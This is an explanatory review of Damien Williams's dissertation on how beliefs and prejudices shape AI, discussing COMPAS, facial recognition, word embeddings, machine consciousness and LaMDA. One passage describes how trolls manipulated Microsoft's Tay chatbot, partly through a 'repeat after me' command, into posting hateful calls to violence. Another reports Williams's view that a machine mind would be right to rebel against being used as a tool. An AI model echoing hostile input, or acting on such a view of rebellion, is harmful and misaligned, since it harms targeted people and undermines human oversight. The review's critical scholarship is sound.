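# Damien P. Williams's dissertation on belief, values, bias and agency in artificial intelligence

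## What is the dissertation, and what does it set out to show?

*Belief, Values, Bias, and Agency: Development of and Entanglement with "Artificial Intelligence"* (2022) is the doctoral dissertation of Damien Patrick Williams, a philosopher of technology. It belongs to science and technology studies (STS), which examines how society, science and technology shape one another. Williams argues that religious and magical beliefs, and prejudices about who counts as fully human, guide the development of AI. Williams concludes that the people AI systems harm most should have power over how companies and governments build them.

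The dissertation's title page is dated July 26, 2022, and Virginia Tech published it on August 15. The university's catalogue lists Ashley Shew Heflin as chair of the five-member committee. She writes on technology and disability as Ashley Shew, and Williams cites her throughout. The five chapters fill 180 pages before the bibliography and move from myth and magic to the values in existing AI research, the history of deciding whose mind counts, theories of knowledge, and finally policy. According to Williams's *Curriculum Vitae*, Williams studied philosophy and religious studies at Georgia State University before starting at Virginia Tech in 2017, and has been an assistant professor of philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte since August 2022.

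### The argument in outline

Williams had been working on these ideas for about fifteen years. In the foreword, Williams recalls that designers and programmers used to be deeply skeptical, and sometimes hostile, when told that human belief could affect "data, code, and math." By 2022 nearly everyone had at least heard of algorithmic bias, but Williams thought people still did not fully appreciate how far the influence of belief goes or which kinds of belief exert it.

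Williams's argument begins with the people who design, train and deploy a system. They draw on what they know of life, and people know different things. Williams illustrates this with eight questions. They include where your keys are when you walk home, what you do when a police officer pulls you over, how long you can stand, if you can stand at all, and how you turn down a romantic advance so that the other person is less likely to assault you. Each question concerns knowledge that some people need every day and others have never had to think about. Designers who have never needed that knowledge are unlikely to build for people who do.

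Williams argues that some of the beliefs that guide design are literally religious or magical. Williams holds that all knowledge eventually rests on a circular justification, labeled "Because", and that people organize their habits and rituals around whatever they have put there. In AI, Williams finds that old stories fill this role, such as those about djinn, the spirits of Islamic tradition whom magicians trap and put to work. Williams also finds a belief that there is one correct kind of mind, body or life, and traces it through eugenics and transhumanism, the view that people can and should upgrade their bodies and minds with technology.

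Engineers who think of their work as pure mathematics deny that it contains beliefs and have no reason to look for them, so their prejudices pass into the product unexamined. The same denial feeds marketing hype, because people who think themselves above magic and faith are easy targets for sellers who know how to use both. Hype hides what the systems and their makers are doing. Customers and officials come to believe that nobody can understand how a system works, which makes it harder for the people it harms to object. Williams concludes that these people can use their experience of how such systems treat them to expose the harm early and reduce it, provided they have real authority and are not merely consulted.

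A reader can agree that prejudiced records produce prejudiced software, and that the people affected should have a say, while doubting that religion or djinn are relevant. Williams answers that the usual terms for discussing bias leave out people's awe of AI and their willingness to believe that nobody can decipher it. The more unusual half of the dissertation depends on whether that awe causes harm or only accompanies systems that would do the same harm without it.

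### A theoretical synthesis

Williams describes the dissertation as "a work of theoretical synthesis". It combines history, recent case studies, religious studies, philosophy of technology and sociology into one theory of how human values enter technology. The evidence consists of other researchers' studies, readings of myths, novels and policy documents, and Williams's own experience as, in the foreword's words, "a queer, neurodivergent Black man" in rooms full of AI researchers. Williams ran no experiment and collected no new dataset. The chapters examine theories one at a time rather than each following a case from start to finish, and Williams then blends the theories into what he calls a lens.

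Work of this kind can show that findings from fields whose researchers rarely read each other's work bear on the same problem. It can also expose an assumption that specialists have stopped noticing. And it can refute the claim that code is neutral with one well-documented case of a prejudiced system, whoever documented it.

A synthesis cannot establish how much of a given harm comes from the designers' beliefs and how much from limited data, haste or cost-cutting. It cannot show that a company would build safer products if it gave marginalized people authority over them, because that would require comparing companies that did with companies that did not. It also inherits the weaknesses of its sources. Williams often cites a dozen sources for a single sentence, which shows that a literature exists but not how strong each study is.

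### The working vocabulary

Williams links belief to engineering through the *sociotechnical imaginary*, a concept the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff developed to describe shared ideas about a technology. These ideas guide how people build and use the technology, and they change as it does. Williams counts science fiction among their sources. Works from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, about manufactured workers who revolt, to the *Terminator* films have helped determine what people think intelligent machines are for. The concept matters to the argument because a myth shared by a whole profession can influence what it funds, teaches and builds, and so explains more than one engineer's private belief.

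Williams uses *bias* to mean any tendency or expectation toward a particular point of view, whereas many writers on AI ethics use it as a synonym for prejudice. In this sense, any person or program that learns to anticipate patterns has a bias, so nobody can build an unbiased AI system. A bias becomes a problem when it is bigoted or when its holder refuses to examine it. The useful questions are whose point of view a system reflects and whether anyone has checked what that point of view leads to.

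Williams calls this checking *bracketing*, a term from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. Edmund Husserl used it for suspending one's everyday assumptions about the world in order to describe experience itself. Williams makes the more modest request that people know their own expectations and allow for them. Someone who does this will ask "What questions haven't I asked?" and whose perspective is missing. But people can only allow for expectations they have noticed, and the most harmful ones are often those that nobody present has noticed.

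Williams draws on *standpoint theory*, whose proponents, including the philosopher Sandra Harding and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, hold that social position affects what a person can know and that marginalized people often see what others miss. To explain why, Williams borrows the idea from the philosophy of technology that people stop noticing a familiar tool and become aware of it again mainly when something goes wrong. A wheelchair user who cannot get through a doorway, for example, knows how wide it is, while people who walk through it have no reason to think about its width. Williams calls this kind of knowledge, which people gain from living in a particular body and social position, *lived experience*.

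Critics object that standpoint theory has no proper account of truth and slides into relativism, the view that every perspective is as good as any other. Williams reports the objection at the start of Chapter 4 and says that answering it is not the dissertation's purpose. A few pages earlier, though, he accepts that a question can have more than one right answer without accepting that all answers are equally right. This partial reply rules out the crudest form of relativism but leaves open how to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

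*Intersectionality* corrects any theory that treats marginalized people as separate groups. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989, arguing that what Black women experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Feminists thinking of white women and antiracists thinking of Black men could both overlook them. Similarly, an auditor who tests for racial differences, and separately for differences between men and women, may approve an AI system that fails Black women in particular. Williams applies the same reasoning to disability, sexuality and class.

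Through *intersubjectivity*, people who treat each other as knowers make knowledge together by checking their experiences against one another's. Williams takes the idea from Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty but objects that they assumed an anonymous subject, with no race, gender or disability. The dissertation uses more specific examples, such as disabled people who use prosthetics or medication comparing their experiences with doctors. Others who have lived through the same thing corroborate one person's complaint, which a doctor may have dismissed.

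Williams promises that this process yields an understanding drawn from many perspectives, not objectivity. He leaves unclear what to do when sincere reports conflict. The closest he comes to a rule is the moral claim that some ways of describing minds and knowledge make it easier for people to oppress and kill one another, while others help everyone to flourish. The risk of such harm is a good reason to be wary of a description, but it doesn't show whether the description is accurate.

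### Why "AI" is in quotation marks

Williams puts "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in quotation marks throughout the dissertation, for two reasons. First, "artificial" suggests a fake, so any intelligence that people might create would have to prove that its experience is real. Yet no existing test could show a conscious experience to be artificial, and anything that can think is really thinking. Second, the label covers many tools that have little in common, which makes it hard to see what any one of them does.

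Williams prefers to call a possible thinking machine an "autonomous created intelligence", a phrase from the futurist Jamais Cascio, or an "autonomous generated intelligence", from the researcher Emily Dare. Williams also favours "machine minds" and "nonbiological intelligence". Dare's phrase shortens to AGI, which in most other writing means artificial general intelligence, so the abbreviation is easy to misread in Williams's later chapters.

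The two reasons are in tension. One is to keep a future mind from being dismissed, and the other is to temper the claims companies make about present software. Williams notes that the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown University gave up the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 2022 only for the second reason, because they mislead the public about what systems can do. The term "machine minds" would hardly help with that. Williams can hold both positions because the dissertation covers both the pattern-finding software that governments and companies already use and machines that might one day be conscious. Williams connects the two by predicting that if a conscious machine ever appears, it will probably grow out of today's corporate, government and military systems and carry their assumptions with it.

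### The SRI workshops

Williams had seen the confusion over names firsthand. In the summer of 2017, SRI International, a research and development organization in Menlo Park, California, held eight weeks of workshops on technology and consciousness, and Williams took part. The overall goal, according to *Technology and Consciousness* (Rushby and Sanchez, 2018), was to assess whether machine consciousness is possible and what it might imply. In a blog post about the series, Williams described "a rotating cast of dozens of researchers" in fields ranging from robotics and neuroscience to comparative religion and psychedelics. The sessions produced roughly 406 pages of notes.

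The group was varied by discipline. Of the 46 attendees, Williams counted fourteen who were not US citizens, twelve women and six people of color. One attendee was hard of hearing, and there was no sign interpreter. None used a wheelchair. Williams reports that, over the eight weeks, it became clear that these experts had no agreed definition of what they were trying to build. More important to Williams, they had not considered what that lack meant for their own fields or for the public's understanding of AI.

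The count shows who was present and who was absent, but not that the group's makeup caused the confusion. Philosophers of every background disagree about consciousness, and a more representative group might well have disagreed too. Williams was also a participant with a view to defend, and the workshops dealt with conscious machines, not the software that sorts job applicants or sets bail. The observation is also old, though Rushby and Sanchez (2022) still considered their report's technical points "valid and up to date" when they reissued it five years after the workshops.

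In much of Chapter 3, Williams argues that any single definition of intelligence or consciousness will exclude some living people, and so does not want everyone to settle on one. Williams would accept deliberate disagreement about what researchers are trying to build, but finds neither consensus "nor even an intentionally divergent multiplicity". Some researchers want better tools and others want new minds, and they do not discuss which project should come first, or why. The choice matters because an owner may switch off a tool at will, and Williams holds that nobody should treat a conscious mind as a mere tool.

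## How, according to Williams, do myths and prejudices get into AI systems?

Williams describes two ways this happens. Old stories give designers the idea that an artificial mind exists to serve. Institutions that have treated people unequally keep records of what they did, and developers train software on those records. Williams treats both as one process because he defines a myth as any story that gives a culture its values and moves it to act, whether or not it is true. The belief that Black people are dangerous is a myth in this sense, and so is the tale of a spirit in a lamp. But there is much stronger evidence that discriminatory records affect software than that tales of spirits do.

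### Bound spirits and obedient machines

Early in Chapter 1, Williams tells the story of King Solomon. In Jewish, Christian and Islamic traditions, Solomon receives a ring and a list of divine names that give him power over spirits, animals, wind and water. He uses them to imprison Asmodai, the king of the demons or, in some versions, of the djinn. The prison holds Asmodai because such a spirit cannot disobey a name of God.

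In Williams's reading of djinn stories, a djinni grants a wish completely, including the parts its master had not thought through, because djinn consist of passion and smokeless fire and understand desire better than people do. In some other traditions, a captured djinni twists its master's wishes for revenge. The golem, a figure of Jewish legend whose maker brings it to life to protect the community, destroys the community's enemies whatever the consequences. In both cases, the servant does exactly what its master told it to do, and the result surprises the master. Williams later reused the comparison in *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024).

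One of Williams's modern examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Trolls targeted it, and within hours it was posting racist, anti-Semitic, misogynist and transphobic messages, including calls to lynch Black rights activists. Some posts were new combinations of what users had written, and others came from a "repeat after me" function that let any user dictate a post. Williams is surprised that people didn't expect this. Tay was like a djinni that has only ever met the evil wizards who trapped it and expects the same of every other human, and Microsoft had given Tay no rules about what to learn or repeat.

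The "repeat after me" posts fit the djinni story well, since Tay followed commands to the letter. The new combinations are closer to *Frankenstein*, which Williams also discusses, where a maker abandons his creation to a hostile world. Tay's case also differs from the djinni story in who gives the orders, because Solomon gets what he asked for, whereas strangers, rather than Microsoft, got what they wanted from Tay. An engineer would say that Microsoft specified Tay's task badly and left its learning open to sabotage, and the comparison with the djinni makes that diagnosis more vivid but adds little to it.

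Williams also claims that such beliefs still guide design, and gives several signs of this. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted AI "partners" whose decisions human operators could question and manage, and Williams sees in this the old wish to command a mind. Programmers call a process that runs in the background a "daemon", which is why notices of undelivered email come from "Mailer-Daemon". The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church, now defunct, for an AI that might stand in for God.

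Levandowski's aim was openly religious, but he is one engineer. A borrowed name shows only that programmers knew the word, and an army has obvious reasons, apart from the stories, to want equipment it can control. To show that the stories still guide research, Williams would need cases in which they led researchers to choose one design over another.

### The Singularity and the soul

The religious parallel is closer for the Singularity, the predicted moment when machine intelligence overtakes or merges with human intelligence and changes everything. Williams traces how transhumanists put the idea together. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann's remark that technological change seemed to be approaching a point after which nothing would be the same. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at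 regular intervals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and others treated this observation as a law, extended it to intelligence in general, and used it to predict when the Singularity would come. Kurzweil, writing in 2005, chose 2045 and predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005.

Williams compares the idea of the Singularity to religious accounts of the end of the world, in which a revelation ends the present age and a perfected one begins. In some versions, computation fills the universe and becomes something like God. Williams also sees a similarity to the Christian story of the Fall, with technology as the way back to Eden.

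Uploading means transferring a person's mind to a computer. Williams calls it "ensoulment" with extra steps, because it works only if a mind can leave its body and run on another material. Williams links that assumption to René Descartes, a Catholic who held that the soul was the true, thinking part of a person. In an imagined dialogue, Williams has technology companies scoff at the word "souls" and then describe uploading minds into an eternal digital universe.

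But uploading does not require a soul. Many philosophers, unlike Descartes, think of a mind as a pattern of activity in a brain, much as a running program is a pattern of activity in a computer. On that view, copying the pattern would copy the mind. They may be wrong, and Williams argues in Chapter 3 that minds depend on their bodies.

A belief with a religious origin can still be true. Chemistry, for example, grew partly out of alchemy. Williams answers that it does not matter whether believers in the Singularity are factually correct, because they have spent decades directing money, time and attention toward their vision of AI and have thereby set the limits of the field. Williams adds that their beliefs about perfect minds are harmful because those beliefs are tied to eugenics.

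This answers the objection, because a false belief can steer research just as a true one can. It also turns the argument into a historical claim about who funded what, and what they would have funded otherwise, and Williams gives no figures on that. Investors who held the same hopes for purely secular reasons might well have funded the same work.

### What "magic" adds

Williams defines magic as the ability of symbols, emotions and other "non-standard" causes to have effects in the world. Jonathan Z. Smith, a historian of religion, argued that scholars could do without the word because the terms "religion", "ritual", "sacrifice", "commerce" and "prayer" already cover what it describes. Williams thinks Smith's list is a reason to keep the word "magic", since no other term combines so many of these things. Williams also uses the word to discuss people's awe of AI.

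Williams defines magic broadly enough to include advertising, credit and the political trick of renaming the estate tax a "death tax". By that standard the marketing of AI is magic, but so is all other marketing. Williams accepts that the definition is broad and values it for unsettling familiar categories. It does capture how sellers can change what people do by changing what they associate with a product, often without people noticing.

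At the end of Chapter 1, Williams calls magic a curse when it binds people against their will. Williams is referring to the systems that companies and governments use on people who never agreed to them. Researchers can measure whether those systems do harm without deciding whether to call them curses.

### How discrimination becomes data

Suppose that police stop and arrest members of one group more often than their conduct warrants. Developers train a program on the arrest records, and the program rates members of that group as a higher risk. Police then watch the group more closely, record more offenses, and take the new records as proof that the rating was right, so the cycle can continue even if no one involved is bigoted.

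Williams takes an early computerized example from *Black Software* (2019), by the media scholar Charlton McIlwain. IBM helped US law enforcement build databases that gave people and places weighted scores for criminality. Staff entered paper records by hand, and the scores regularly rated Black people and neighborhoods as higher risks, which led police to send more officers. Police also sent more officers when a "high risk" person was in a "low risk" neighborhood. Williams regards these systems as forerunners of today's predictive policing.

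Some states use algorithms to decide how much help disabled people get, and Williams argues that these algorithms carry assumptions about the right way to live that go back to nineteenth-century institutions. Some self-driving cars have failed to classify people in wheelchairs or on crutches as pedestrians. Their developers may have too few records of wheelchair users, which is a different problem from that of the police databases, which hold too many records of Black people.

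### Facial recognition

Both problems appear in facial recognition. Williams begins with Kodak's "Shirley card", a reference photograph of a white woman that was the industry standard from 1954. The first woman pictured was named Shirley. Technicians considered a picture properly balanced if her skin looked right. Kodak formulated its film and processing for white skin, and Williams reports that photographs rendered dark skin reliably only after photographers had worked out how to show dark wood and dark horses.

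In 2009 two shop employees filmed a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed the white employee's face around the room but stayed still for the Black employee. Some Nikon cameras wrongly detected blinking when Asian people smiled. Williams presents these failures as a continuation of Kodak's choices about film. A plausible link is that manufacturers were still treating white faces as the normal case when they tested their products. Film chemistry can't have caused the failures directly, because face-tracking software works differently.

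Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured the gap in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The programs mislabeled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A company that reported only its overall accuracy would have hidden the difference.

Williams connects this finding to the use of mugshots in facial recognition. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which falsely matched 28 of them to people in a mugshot database. Williams argues that most facial recognition systems are trained on mugshots and that police photograph Black people disproportionately, so the systems learn to label darker faces as criminal.

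That explanation conflates two uses of photographs. Developers have trained many systems on pictures from the web, while police mainly use mugshots as the collection they search. Confusing two faces is also different from classifying either person as a criminal. Even with these distinctions, the loop still works. If police arrest Black people disproportionately, the collection holds more Black faces, so each search has more chances to return the wrong Black person. Buolamwini and Gebru's result gives reason to expect such errors but doesn't measure them, because labeling a face as female is a different task from identifying whose face it is.

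### COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the use of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. The reporters compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years, counting a new arrest as reoffending. In the figures below, from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, "higher risk" means a medium or high score.

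| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

The first two rows are ProPublica's case against the program. It wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones, and its mistakes about white defendants were more often in their favor. The developer, Northpointe, pointed to a comparison like the one in the third row, where a higher-risk score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Under its later name, equivant, the company published *Response to ProPublica*, which "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias.

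Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about their own measure. For any group,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

where p is the share of the group who reoffend, called the base rate, and PPV is the share of flagged people who do. The false positive rate is the first row of the table and the false negative rate is the second. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of the error rates has to differ, unless the program flags only people who go on to reoffend or catches none of them.

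For example, suppose 510 people reoffend in one group of 1,000 and 390 in another. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 306 people and wrongly flags 204, or 42% of the 490 who do not reoffend. In the second, it correctly flags 234 and wrongly flags 156, or 26% of the 610 who do not. The program does not use race as an input. To equalize these error rates, its designers would have to let the same score correspond to different chances of reoffending in different groups.

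A designer must therefore choose, and as Chouldechova notes, fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice can affect sentencing. If a higher-risk score added a year to a defendant's sentence, then with the error rates in the table, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would get sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who also would not have reoffended.

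Williams's account of the investigation leaves out this dispute and gets some of the facts wrong. Williams writes that COMPAS recommended a harsher sentence for a Black man with no prior offenses than for a white man with a record, although by the program's own calculations the Black man was less likely to reoffend. The program rated the Black defendants as more likely to reoffend, which was what ProPublica objected to. The case closest to Williams's description is that of Bernard Parker, who is Black, had a prior offense for resisting arrest without violence, and scored 10. Dylan Fugett, who is white and had a prior offense for attempted burglary, scored 3. Broward County used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial, not in sentencing.

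Scores did affect sentences elsewhere. In Wisconsin, a judge who had seen Paul Zilly's scores rejected a plea deal for a year in jail and gave him two years in prison. The judge later cut this to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without COMPAS. There is less evidence for the last step of the loop in Broward. ProPublica found that defendants with higher scores were detained slightly longer before trial, but this may be because poorer defendants couldn't pay bond, and the judge in charge of most of the hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

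Williams blames the disparity on training data. Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so ProPublica could not check this. None of the 137 questions defendants may have to answer asks about race, but one asks whether a parent ever went to jail. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the great majority of the questions are not used in the risk score. Still, Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it was hard to build a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out made the score less accurate.

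Williams's loop raises a more serious problem for Northpointe's defense. The base rates of 51% and 39% are based on arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, policing causes part of the gap, and a program can look equally accurate for both groups because the police have distorted its scores and the outcomes in the same direction. The Broward figures cannot show how large that distortion is.

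### Word embeddings

A word embedding is a list of numbers representing a word. A program computes it from the words that tend to appear nearby in a large body of text, so words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used embeddings to measure prejudice. Their test measures how close a word such as "engineer" is, on average, to a set of male words compared with a set of female words. They modeled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people's reactions to detect biases.

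The embeddings reproduced human prejudices. Male words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were closer to science words than female words, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022). Caliskan and her colleagues also found that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) supported this result with a larger set of words.

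Williams writes that the most widely used training data for language software is the Enron Corpus, a collection of more than 600,000 emails that became public during the fraud case against the energy company. A narrow class of executives wrote the emails in "gendered, powered, and racialized ways". As evidence that developers use the corpus widely, Williams cites a Google Scholar search for its name, which shows that researchers mention it often.

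But the embeddings in the 2017 study were not trained on the Enron emails. One of the models had learned from 840 billion words, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019). Even if every Enron email were a thousand words long, the whole collection would contain less than a thousandth as many. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives Wikipedia and Google News as examples of the sources. Williams also writes that developers train such systems on published word-association studies, but Caliskan and her colleagues compared their results with those studies rather than training on them.

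The correction helps Williams's larger argument. The prejudice came from the ordinary writing of a great many people, which is hard to replace. If it had come from one company's executives, developers could have removed it by dropping one file.

Developers later trained chatbots to avoid prejudiced answers, with partial success. Xuechunzi Bai, Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, gave eight such models a similar word-association test. They found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, including links between Black people and crime, even in models that did well when asked about prejudice directly. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

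## What does it say about machine minds, and who should decide how AI is built?

Arrest records and word embeddings contain prejudices about what people are like. In Chapter 3, Williams argues that researchers have also built prejudice about who counts as a person into the tests they would use to recognize a thinking machine. Belief in one correct kind of person supported eugenics and went on to shape tests of intelligence and consciousness. Every such test excludes some living people, so no single test can be free of prejudice.

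### The "right kind" of person

Williams uses "right kind" bias to mean the belief that there is one correct kind of mind, body, skin, gender, sexuality, life or religion. People who hold it tend to conclude that only those who fit are really human. In the United States, officials judged people in institutions unfit and had them sterilized against their will, and state fairs held "Better Baby" and "Fitter Family" competitions. Nazi Germany labeled some groups "life unworthy of life".

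Williams traces the belief into the space age. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, who coined the word "cyborg" in 1960, proposed medicating astronauts to prevent psychosis. They worked at Rockland State Hospital in New York. The disability scholar Alison Kafer points out that staff there held many patients indefinitely and medicated them heavily.

This part of the history is sound, since eugenicists ranked people openly. Williams also ties "right kind" bias to logical positivism, which he describes as the belief that questions about reality have single correct answers that anyone can test. This link is harder to accept, because the logical positivists formed their movement in the 1920s, some forty years after Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics". A person can also hold that belief without the bias. For example, someone can think there is one true answer to whether an octopus feels pain,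 and also think that many very different creatures feel pain.

### What the tests inherit

The inheritance is clearest for IQ tests, which helped eugenicists decide who was unfit. It is less direct for the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person exchanging written messages with it takes it for a human, and the mirror test, which an animal passes if it recognizes its own reflection. Williams objects that both tests take a human trait as the mark of a mind, and that a creature may have a different kind of self.

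That is a resemblance to eugenic testing, not evidence that the Turing test came from it. When Turing proposed his test in 1950, he acknowledged that a machine might think in an unhuman way and fail. Williams accepts that Turing did not mean the test to settle whether machines can think, and criticizes people who use it as if it did.

A bad history is a reason to check whether a test's old assumptions still affect its results, as they do when doctors measure a Black patient's breathing with a device set to expect smaller lungs. But the history alone does not show that the test is wrong. Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of the mathematics of correlation, were both eugenicists, and ProPublica's reporters used statistics that descend from theirs to expose the disparities in COMPAS.

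To show that tests for minds exclude living people, Williams cites people who are conscious although they lack much of the cerebral cortex, and others who recovered full consciousness after severe brain injuries. Ian Waterman taught himself to move again after a virus destroyed his sense of where his body was. If scientists treated any one brain structure or bodily sense as necessary for a mind, they would conclude that some of these people don't have one. A blind person would fail the mirror test, and a person who does not use language would fail Turing's.

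These cases show that failing a test does not prove the absence of a mind. They also depend on our knowing that the people in them are conscious, which observers learn from what those people do and report. So Williams has to trust some evidence of consciousness to show that a particular test misses it.

So no single test should decide who has a mind. Williams goes further and concludes that any proposed test is "wholly insufficient for assessing minds at all". But evidence can be useful without being decisive, as a patient's temperature is useful to a doctor even though many sick people have no fever.

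### Methods that weigh many indicators

Some researchers now use evidence in that way. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. One was global workspace theory, on which a mental state becomes conscious when the rest of the mind can use its contents. An indicator raises or lowers their confidence that a system is conscious but does not settle the question. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

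Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined 206 indicators under 13 views of what consciousness is. They asked experts how likely a system was to have each indicator, and treated none as necessary or sufficient. The result strongly favored consciousness in chickens and weighed against it, though not decisively, in the language models of 2024.

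Williams's argument against single tests does not apply to these methods. The model rates chickens as probably conscious even though chickens cannot hold a written conversation, so it would do the same for a person who failed several tests.

Other parts of the argument do apply. Shiller and colleagues admit that researchers developed most of the theories to describe humans, and that nobody knows how strictly to apply them to anything else. One of their indicators is a score on a set of visual puzzles meant to measure "fluid intelligence", which is close to the IQ testing that Williams attacks. They weighted the 13 views after approaching about 30 specialists in philosophy of mind and cognitive science, and Williams would ask whose perspectives that group left out.

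Butlin and colleagues also started from a contested assumption, the working hypothesis that consciousness depends on performing the right computations, whatever the material (*When Should We Protect AI?*, 2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some theorists reject this because they think consciousness needs living tissue. Williams has a related reason for doubt, holding that a mind's thinking depends on its body. Butlin and colleagues have since argued that their method can accommodate other theories.

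Williams advises anyone trying to define consciousness to stop, accept that they will be wrong, and try to make their error do as little harm as possible. Limiting the harm requires some estimate of the odds that a machine is conscious, because people can err in two directions. Shiller and colleagues point out that people may use a conscious being as a mere tool, or give an unfeeling machine consideration at the expense of people and animals.

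### LaMDA

In June 2022, a month before the date on the dissertation's title page, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient and deserved rights. He and a coworker had interviewed it over several sessions. After his superiors dismissed the claim, he published the transcripts. Google put him on paid leave and denied that LaMDA was sentient.

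Critics called Lemoine gullible, and some brought up his religion and neurodivergence. Williams points out that a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had suggested in *The Economist* a few days earlier that AI was moving toward consciousness, and nobody mocked him in the same way. Agüera y Arcas's claim advertised Google's products, while Lemoine's would have required Google to consider its obligations to one of them.

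Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team, objected that talk of sentience distracts from the prejudice in AI systems and the environmental harm they cause. Williams agrees that those harms are real, and thinks nobody should trust a company that says it has created a mind. But he argues that strict definitions of mind also harm people now. When the public uses a test to dismiss a machine, it comes to rely a little more on tests of who counts as a real person, which people in power have long used against disabled people and others.

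Williams names nobody whom the LaMDA dispute harmed in this way. Whether denying that LaMDA has a mind could do such harm depends on the reason given. Arguing that it has no mind because it repeats other people's phrases would also count against autistic people who speak in borrowed phrases. A reason that threatens no human being is that engineers trained LaMDA on a vast record of human conversation, so it would produce talk of feelings whether or not it had any.

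This answer does not address Gebru and Mitchell's concern about limited attention. Williams has a better reply elsewhere in the chapter, where he argues that the remedy is to give marginalized people power over the work, whether developers are making tools or minds. If he is right, people can act on the harms Gebru and Mitchell describe without first settling whether LaMDA is sentient.

### Agency without personhood

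Something can have "agency," in the sense used in the dissertation's title, without having a mind. Williams draws on actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed in the 1980s and which counts anything that changes what others do as an actor, whether or not it intends anything. When the Wisconsin judge saw Paul Zilly's COMPAS scores and rejected his plea deal, the scores were an actor in the case. Williams values the theory because it lets people discuss what AI does without first debating whether machines are persons, a debate that can slight humans whose rights are under threat.

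The theory could also give companies an excuse, because they could say that their software acted and they did not. Williams rejects this excuse and insists that code consists of people's choices. An actor-network account of Zilly's case would have to include the company that designed the score and the court that adopted it.

Whether people owe machines moral consideration is a separate question. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that robots are tools, and that people should not build any they would have obligations to. The philosopher David Gunkel would extend moral consideration to machines, and challenges the usual requirement that a thing be a conscious agent to deserve it.

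Williams is closer to Gunkel. He compares machines with nonhuman animals and with the rivers that Māori regard as ancestors, and thinks a machine mind would be right to rebel against being used as a tool. He is skeptical of official interest in the subject. A 2016 draft European Parliament report proposed a status of "electronic persons", but by his count it mentioned robots as possible persons three times and legal liability nearly thirty times.

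Williams overstates his disagreement with Bryson. He cites her 2010 paper once for the view that people should not try to make humanlike minds, and once as an example of wanting to build capable minds and keep them as slaves. The first reading is fairer. Both writers think it would be wrong to create a conscious being and use it as a tool.

Bryson and Williams differ over whether people can avoid creating a machine mind. Bryson treats it as a design choice, while Williams thinks people are more likely to produce one by accident than on purpose. If he is right, a rule against building such minds will not be enough. Somebody will also have to recognize a mind created by accident, which will require the kind of evidence Williams distrusts.

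### How do you walk home?

Chapter 4 combines standpoint theory, intersectionality and intersubjectivity into one account of how people learn what a technology will do to them. Williams's question "How do you walk home?" can serve as an example, though he does not work through one himself.

A woman who has been followed by strangers may hold her keys ready, keep to lit streets and know which shops stay open late. In standpoint theory, this counts as knowledge that a designer may lack. Intersectionality matters because women do not all face the same dangers. A Black trans woman may have to weigh the danger from strangers against the danger from police, so a well-patrolled street is not necessarily safer for her. A woman in a wheelchair may find that the lit street has no ramps.

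When these women compare what they know, their knowledge becomes intersubjective. One person's unease about a street could be a mistake, but if many people report the same trouble there, the developers of a navigation app have good reason to change how it chooses routes.

Williams also explains why such knowledge seldom reaches developers. Following philosophers such as Miranda Fricker and Kristie Dotson, he argues that institutions discount what some people say because of who they are. He cites a study of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which reviewers rated women's work above men's only when they did not know the programmer's gender. He adds that members of a profession can feel that a report contradicting their beliefs threatens their place in the world, and may respond by shutting out whoever made it.

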